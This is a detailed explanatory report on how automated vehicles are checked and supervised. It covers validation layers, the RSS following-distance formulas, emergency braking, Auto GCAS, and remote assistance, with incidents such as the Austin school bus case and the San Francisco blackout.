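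In its August 2026 account, Waymo describes its validation layer as separate from the driving model and essential to running driverless cars at scale. The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one would break a limit or risk a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so at least part of the check seems to be learned. Using learned software here is understandable, because a formula can give the distance a car needs to stop but cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals. However, a learned check can make the kinds of mistakes that other learned software makes. In this account, Waymo does not say how often the layer rejects a trajectory or what the car does next.

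### From a rejection to a replacement or a stop

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement called the simplex architecture. A complex controller normally drives the car. If a safety condition fails, a switch transfers control to a much simpler controller, and returns it only once the condition holds by some margin. Without that margin, control could pass back and forth several times a second.

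Suppose the planner proposes to pull out round the parked van from the earlier example, and the check finds the oncoming car too close. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that would replace the command with a simple one, to follow the lane and slow down. The system's monitor also rejects commands that are safe now but would make the trip impossible to complete, such as a turn that leads only into a restricted area.

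*AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system, first tries to find a better option than slowing down by planning a recovery trajectory, which it must verify before the car may follow it. It runs lighter checks during the manoeuvre and brakes or makes another plan if there is a new hazard or a stall. When the manoeuvre ends, it tests the normal planner's proposals again. If no trajectory passes at any stage, the car brakes cautiously, and this last resort is exempt from the test that every other trajectory must pass. The exemption makes sense because the car has to do something, but it means the software may brake without having verified that braking is safe.

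A trajectory also has to be rejected early enough for the car to respond. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that monitors should intervene before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in the sensors, the computer and the brakes. At 20 metres per second, a car travels six metres during a total delay of 0.3 seconds. Even when a monitor detects a failure, the planner may not have time to find a new trajectory, particularly if the failure has also degraded the car's sensing.

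Some monitors check the network instead of the trajectory, for example by detecting scenes unlike its training data. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a model's trajectory with the model's written description of the manoeuvre. These two outputs often disagreed in tests of Alpamayo. If the text describes a nudge to the left and the trajectory goes right, at least one is probably wrong, though agreement doesn't make a manoeuvre safe.

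### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed the best-known set of fixed limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It cannot prevent every crash, since a car boxed in by traffic on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. The rules cover following other cars, cutting in, right of way, areas with limited visibility and the duty to avoid a crash where possible.

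The rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The front car, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can, at $b_f$. It travels $v_f^2/2b_f$ before stopping. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may be accelerating at up to $a$ in the meantime. It covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ in that time and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ until it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

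$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

If the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, comparing their stopping points is enough. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped.

Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car:

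$$10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

This is about two seconds of driving, close to the rule of thumb that many drivers learn.

If the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the rear car may do anything for half a second except accelerate by more than the limit. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and the required response, if it starts at that moment, prevents the collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, explains that while the gap is safe, the planner may accelerate or brake freely within the car's limits. The proof therefore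 doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

### The numbers behind the proof

The answer depends heavily on the assumed values. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 |
| Rear car brakes at 8 | 12.8 |
| Rear car brakes at 3 | 58.8 |
| Front car brakes at 10 | 45.4 |
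| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 |

The main criticism of RSS is that a car cannot know these values. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the front car may have upgraded brakes, while the rear car's may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes and bends reduce the grip available for braking, and one car may be on clear tarmac while the other is on ice. For two cars at 25 metres per second, the safe following distances they calculate range from 1.4 to 727 metres. A car that always assumed the worst would be useless on a dry summer day. These critics wanted RSS to succeed, since Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of them.

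Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula. If the rear car in the example braked at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula would give a safe distance of zero. But the rear car would hit the front one while both were still moving, unless it started at least 1.9 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover cases where its brakes are stronger.

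Koopman and colleagues handle this uncertainty by dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own bounds, and applying the proof within each set. The safe distance could be about 40 metres in a set for flat, dry motorways and nearly 700 metres in one for icy roads. The software chooses the set from evidence such as the weather, the map and perhaps an occasional test of the brakes, and it can switch to a cautious set before a bridge that may have frozen. This is an improvement because a car can gather evidence about whether a road is icy, though Koopman and colleagues accept that it may look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere. If the software chooses the wrong set, the proof for that set offers no protection.

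*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends using reasonable assumptions rather than worst-case ones, since human drivers do this all the time, and suggests adjusting them to local norms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these assumptions, which would let people supervise braking decisions that happen too fast to approve one by one. A regulator can decide in advance the hardest braking by the car ahead that software must allow for, and the software can apply that limit many times a second. The regulator would also be deciding which crashes the safety proof does not cover.

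### Automatic emergency braking

Most new cars already have a simpler check, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked. Unlike a validation layer, it usually has no planned trajectory to test, so it has to predict collisions from the car's current movement and give the driver time to act.

In 2016, carmakers pledged to fit automatic braking to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. They had done so by December 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers. The pledge set a low standard, since a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles an hour. Many current systems do much better.

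A 2024 federal rule requires more of automatic emergency braking, including that it avoid crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. In November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group's complaint that the government is meanwhile speeding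 up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

High speeds are harder partly because the car needs more distance to stop. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and 48 metres from 100. At the higher speed, the system has to assess an object reliably from four times as far away, possibly at night.

NHTSA has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. If 100 million cars each braked unnecessarily once every ten years, there would be 10 million false stops a year. Developers can also end up weakening a check that brakes too readily. Uber added the one-second delay that contributed to the Tempe crash because it feared false alarms.

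### When stopping is dangerous

A Level 4 car that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Which condition counts as minimal risk depends on what the car can still do. A car with a failing computer may have to stop in its lane, while one that has lost one camera might safely reach the next exit. The Waymo car with a branch lodged on it drove back to its depot using its other sensors, which was probably safer than stopping in traffic.

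Stopping shifts some of the risk to whoever is behind. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6. By the same calculation as before, without the acceleration, this driver needs a gap of about 38 metres, and many drivers leave less. If the first car brakes at 4 instead, a gap of 13.5 metres is enough, but the car takes 50 metres to stop rather than 25. Gentle braking is therefore a better fallback when the car can no longer rely on its plan, and hard braking is better when someone is in the road. Under RSS, a crash from behind would usually be the following driver's responsibility, but the passengers could still be hurt.

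A car should also avoid stopping on a level crossing, in a tunnel or just beyond a blind bend if it can still move. It may be unable to stop on an icy slope. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that starts down a dry hill, meets ice halfway and slides to the bottom. They suggest that cars should usually stop in conditions their designers didn't plan for, but that designers should prepare other responses to failures they can foresee.

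### Geofences and ground-collision avoidance

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a landing. Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft in an emergency. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the system's one recorded activation outside testing succeeded. That is encouraging, but one success is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

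A geofence is a boundary, stored in a drone's software, that limits where it may fly. A person draws it before the flight and usually chooses what happens if the drone reaches it. In the PX4 autopilot, for example, the drone can warn its operator, hold its position, return or land. The software has to respond before the drone reaches the boundary, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second that slows at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. An error of 50 metres in the drone's estimate of its own position also shifts the effective boundary by 50 metres.

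The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a much longer record. It predicts a fighter jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them away from it would interfere with their work. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment to act, and pilots can override it.

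Shapiro describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness during a hard turn. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. The instructor had understood the problem but could not control the student's jet.

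In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved between 2014 and July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the other main developer, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. The system has also saved an F-22 over Alaska, the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

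These are good results, but avoiding the ground suits an automatic check unusually well because the ground does not move, the map is available beforehand, and climbing is nearly always the right response. Cars have no manoeuvre as reliably safe. Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL has developed a system that does, but says the system still needs a suitable data link between aircraft.

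### How much a check should forbid

Waymo argues that hard checks are needed because even the best models make things up. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that a car cannot discard a bad answer and try again. The opposing argument is that fixed limits also block good driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model of that name, acknowledges that the responses it requires can make rides less comfortable and use more fuel. A strict ban on crossing the centre line would prevent the detour round a puddle that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave as an example.

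How much a check helps depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. As an invented example, suppose that one in a million of a planner's trajectories would cause a crash, and that the check catches 99 per cent of these but also rejects one in 10,000 of the good ones. It then blocks about 100 good trajectories for every crash it prevents. If more than about 1 per cent of those needless interventions caused a crash, the check would cause more crashes than it prevented. If the planner were ten times as safe, that threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Someone who expects learned drivers to keep improving might therefore also expect today's checks to become a hindrance.

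The risk of blocking good trajectories is a reason to keep checks narrow, but only a weak reason to remove them. A layer that rejects only physically impossible movements and likely collisions should block few good trajectories, and the cost function or training can handle puddles and lane lines. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that developers can add such checks without abandoning end-to-end learning, and that most published work on end-to-end systems offers better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees.

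### What a check cannot catch

A validation layer cannot reject a trajectory for hitting something that the car has not detected. A bad forecast can also make the check fail. In the Tempe crash, a check that relied on Uber's predictions would have approved the trajectory until 1.5 seconds before impact. Volvo's separate emergency braking system did much better when Volvo simulated the crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to be able to detect any object. If each missed one object in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But if a shared cause, such as thick spray, blinded both systems to one object in 10,000, that cause alone would make joint misses about 100 times as common. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it wrote earlier that the network that generates trajectories also outputs signals for validating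 them. Any error in those signals could affect both the trajectory and the check, though the layer may also use other information.

A check can also fail because it relies on a false assumption, even when the software perceives the scene accurately. For example, it may assume that the car ahead can stop only as fast as its brakes allow. If that car hits a fallen boulder, it stops far more abruptly, and if it swerves away, it may reveal a stationary vehicle that is already too close. Checks against traffic law have a similar weakness, because the software has to recognize which rule applies. Waymo checks every trajectory against traffic law, but its cars have still driven past stopped school buses.

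## Human supervision of driving: drivers, remote assistants and remote drivers

A person can catch mistakes that the software's own checks miss, but only if they are watching or the car contacts them in time. In a Tesla running FSD (Supervised), that person is the driver, usually the car's owner. In a test car, it is usually a paid safety driver. Many driverless taxis carry only passengers, and any human help comes from an office that may be on another continent.

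### An attentive driver

The driver monitoring system in FSD (Supervised) uses a cabin camera and a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel to check that the driver is watching the road. According to Tesla, the warnings become more insistent if the driver stays inattentive, ending with an instruction to take over immediately. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop.

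A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether they have understood the scene. Tesla's evidence that its drivers pay attention comes largely from this monitoring. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, 2.5 per cent came within seven seconds after a warning from the system, and 0.6 per cent came within seven seconds after it had told the driver to look at the road. Tesla presents these figures as a sign of high attentiveness, but they amount to about 13 million lane changes soon after a warning, 3 million of them soon after the driver had been looking elsewhere.

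These cases matter because Tesla wants European regulators to let the car start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver. To support this request, Tesla reports that more than 90 per cent of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed a lane line. Those drivers were in Tesla's European engineering cars, so customers on a familiar commute may be less careful.

### A safety driver or attendant

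The Uber operator in the Tempe crash was a safety driver. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who supervises the car and can take over immediately. A company must complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before it may test an ordinary car with nobody at the wheel, or 500,000 miles for a heavy truck. Fifty thousand miles without a crash would be consistent with a true rate as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles, so the requirement mainly screens out poor systems. The DMV also wants a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk.

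California used to collect reports of every "disengagement", in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies now report takeovers that follow a system failure, along with hard braking and cars that get stuck. The new reports may not include takeovers where the car misjudged a gap but nothing malfunctioned.

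Some taxi services keep an attendant on board after they stop using a safety driver. An attendant in the passenger seat cannot reach the pedals, so they can do less in an emergency than a safety driver. It can be hard for outsiders to know when a company has stopped using attendants. Tesla's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. But *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still treated fully driverless operation there as new in August 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven more than a million unsupervised miles by 3 September.

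In November 2026, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides without an attendant, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT Home, *Tesla Robotaxi Launches in Fort Worth*, 2026). Yan also counts a service in California, which is not among these seven (*Tesla's Driverless Ride-Hailing Service Now Operates in Eight US Cities*, 2026). Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari notes that this figure may include supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December.

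### One remote request

Suppose a Waymo taxi reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* uses a similar case to explain remote assistance. The car sends a question about which lane is closed, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available agent trained for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected.

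The agent can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it to consider. Until the agent answers, the car's software keeps deciding whether to drive or wait. Waymo says the car resolves most of its questions before an answer arrives. When one does arrive, the car checks it against current sensor data and may follow it immediately, follow it later or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car then backed up to make room. The agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

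A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The agent also needs time to look and decide, which brings Waymo's total to "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, the same car would travel 69 metres. Remote assistance is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not intend it for that.

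### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies questions about remote assistance. Their replies, and the later figures in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, are the fullest public account of how the industry uses remote assistance.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
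| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 or 250 | No |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

Working conditions vary too. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's assistants work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

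None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help its cars. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argues that the numbers would mislead because companies count different things. That concern is reasonable, since Waymo's requests include checks on whether a car is clean, but a regulator could address it by defining what counts as a request. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, which doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

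Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can get. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Together the agents work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars complete about 400,000 paid trips in that time, which allows an average of at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip. If each request took 20 seconds, an average trip could involve anywhere from almost no requests to about five, so it is impossible to tell from the staffing figure whether Waymo's cars need help rarely or routinely.

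Markey's report also criticizes Waymo, the only company with assistants overseas, for basing about half of them there and for accepting their Philippine driving licences. It is reasonable to want assistants to know American traffic law, although Waymo says it trains them on local rules. The report's concern about delay is weaker, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant needs several seconds to answer. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance.

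### Whether advice is part of driving

Waymo describes remote assistance as "advice, not control". It says its agents do not continuously monitor cars or drive them, and that the car can reject their suggestions. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visited a centre for several days and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but it cannot show how often agents give wrong answers.

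In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a remote agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He thinks the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving hides this. Waymo has called an agent's answer just one additional input, and Koopman replies that the same is true of the accelerator pedal in a modern car. He suggests that a Waymo taxi may drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help, then return to Level 4.

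California's definitions support the first part of his argument. They include recognizing and classifying objects among the driving tasks, and define a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of those tasks in real time. An agent who identifies a traffic light therefore seems to be a remote driver. But under the same rules, someone who provides "information or advice" is a remote assistant, so the two categories overlap.

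The comparison with Level 2 is less convincing. A Level 2 driver has to watch for every hazard, whereas a remote assistant answers one question and has no duty to notice a child running out on the other side of the car. Calling this Level 2 would suggest more supervision than anyone is providing. Koopman more usefully proposes judging the safety of the car and its remote assistants together, because an error by either can cause harm.

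### The school bus in Austin

That happened on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car approached a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before 8 a.m. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes clear weather and a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two lanes each way with no barrier between them, and Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop.

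The Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped first. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

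Every company told Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office rightly treats this case as evidence against that claim. His office also asks whether the agent lacked a US licence or had a slow connection. But the agent was in Michigan, so the mistake did not come from the overseas staff who worry Markey most, and Waymo's American centres have a shorter delay than its overseas ones.

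A car can easily reject a path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors provide independent evidence about the cyclist. It is much harder for the car to reject an answer to a question that it sent because it was unsure. As an invented example, suppose the software is 90 per cent confident that the bus's signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active become

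$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 0.09$$

or a probability of about 8 per cent. If agents are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the probability is 50 per cent. How far the car should trust an answer therefore depends on the agents' error rate, which Waymo does not publish. Even 8 per cent is a high chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus. A limit on risk, like the one in the blocked-lane example, would have kept the car where it was until a second agent had looked.

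Waymo's cars have passed school buses because of software faults as well as remote advice. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because its software could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then carry on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. This may be true, since five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but it does not mean that the cars reliably stay stopped. The NTSB is also looking into an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

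On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March. That is encouraging, though a car can break the rule without being cited.

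### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also requests confirmation that it is safe to go, and waits until a remote assistant replies. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that this arrangement worked without notable trouble for the first few hours.

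At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and agents took longer to answer. Cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

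City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency workers moved two of the cars themselves. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 30 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. If 66 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by six a minute. After 55 minutes, 330 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five and a half minutes. Waymo can run a large fleet with few agents because its cars usually need help at different times, but the blackout caused them to need it at the same time.

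The case also qualifies Waymo's claim that an agent's answer is just one more input. At those junctions, the human was in the loop, because the car would not go until someone replied. Waiting was cautious for a single car, but it blocked the streets when many cars did it at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and should reduce requests. Both are sensible fixes for a power cut, but they may not help when something else affects many cars at once, such as a flood or a mobile network failure.

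### Moving a stuck car

Some problems require someone to move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a Waymo taxi that stopped sideways during a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in, and drove it to a parking garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

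Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get off a fast road. When Waymo wrote to Markey in February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators can go further and take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less, then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car from a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

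The speed limit makes sense because the operator sees a delayed picture and the car receives each command late. Tesla has not published its delays, but if the delay were 0.3 seconds each way, a car going at 10 miles an hour would travel 2.7 metres before it could respond to something in the picture, even if the operator reacted instantly. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would travel 8.3 metres.

Remote driving adds risks, including a new target for hackers, and Aurora cites security as one advantage of not allowing it. But the Austin case suggests that a slow, limited version could be worth having. It could matter even more for a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a police officer to use.

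### What the crash figures measure

Waymo reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This result can't be credited to a driver in the car, but it reflects the combined performance of the cars, their remote assistants and everyone who decides when to suspend the service.

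Comparing the same areas removes one large source of bias, since city streets differ from rural highways. Differences in the time of day, the weather or the age of the vehicles could still bias the comparison. Waymo did the calculation itself, but outsiders can check it more easily because the company does not redact the crash descriptions it sends to NHTSA.

Chance probably does not explain such a large difference. The California State Assembly counts seven serious-injury crashes and two deaths among all the crashes that self-driving companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If all seven serious crashes were Waymo's, the long-run figure could plausibly be as high as about 14, given random variation. Doubling Waymo's rate would still leave a reduction of 80 per cent. There is much less evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have only about four fatal crashes in 127 million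 miles at the rate Mobileye's researchers gave.

Tesla's figures answer a different question. It compares FSD (Supervised) with people driving Teslas manually, both with and without active safety features such as automatic braking. These are its reductions in major collisions in North America, away from motorways:

| Type of road | Compared with manual driving with safety features (%) | Compared with manual driving without them (%) |
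|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 69 | 90 |
| Urban collector roads | 50 | 74 |
| Local streets | 40 | 71 |

The first column is the fairer comparison because the second also includes the effect of the safety features. Together, the columns imply that manually driven Teslas with those features crash about half to two-thirds less often than those without them.

Drivers choose when to use FSD (Supervised), and Tesla states that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose that, with or without the system, cars have one crash per million miles in easy conditions and three in hard ones. If half of manual driving is in easy conditions and half in hard ones, its rate is two crashes per million miles. If 90 per cent of the miles driven with the system are easy, its rate is 1.2. The system would then appear 40 per cent safer, which matches Tesla's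 result for local streets, without being any safer. In this example, the choice of conditions could lower the crash rate by at most 50 per cent, so Tesla's 69 per cent reduction on main roads would be harder to explain this way.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would measure the car and driver together. Without a driver, one system might crash ten times per million miles and another once. If drivers prevented 95 per cent of the first system's crashes and half of the second's, both would crash 0.5 times per million miles. To distinguish the two systems, Tesla would need to show how often drivers intervened and what the car would have done otherwise.

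The same problem affects Tesla's European tests, in which trained drivers supervised its engineering cars for 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. The result is also consistent with a true rate of up to one such collision in about 264,000 miles.

Crash rates miss some failures, such as the Austin school bus case and most of the stops in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars rarely injure anyone seriously, but it gives little information about whether they obey the law around children or keep out of an ambulance's way.

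### Rules on supervising driving

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. NHTSA collects crash reports and can investigate defects, as it has with the school buses. Zoox is a partial exception because it operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

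California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the state's rules the most comprehensive in the nation. A remote assistant must hold a valid driving licence (a foreign one counts), have training for each type of request they handle, and be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. A company must explain how it decides how many assistants are on duty, but the rules for assistants set no minimum. Its safety case must give the average and longest delays, with evidence that the car can cope with them. These provisions are in the rules for testing, and California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) extended them to commercial services.

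Remote drivers must meet stricter conditions, including having held a licence for three years. Limits on working hours also apply to remote drivers of heavy trucks, but not to those of taxis.

Some of the rules address problems like those in the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the car's situation. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms the date. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's order. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The notice carries no set penalty.

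California's new reports on stuck cars cover only cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives them. They would leave out over 96 per cent of the long stops during the blackout, because those cars eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission does count stops of two minutes or more. Waymo first claimed that its blackout figures were confidential, then published them voluntarily. It still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

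California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so someone using Tesla's supervised system counts as an ordinary driver. In January 2026, the commission was considering what a taxi company should tell passengers if its drivers use such a system. Waymo argued that these companies should have to obtain passengers' consent and should not be allowed to call the service a "robotaxi". Waymo competes with Tesla, but it is fair to distinguish a service with human drivers from a robotaxi.

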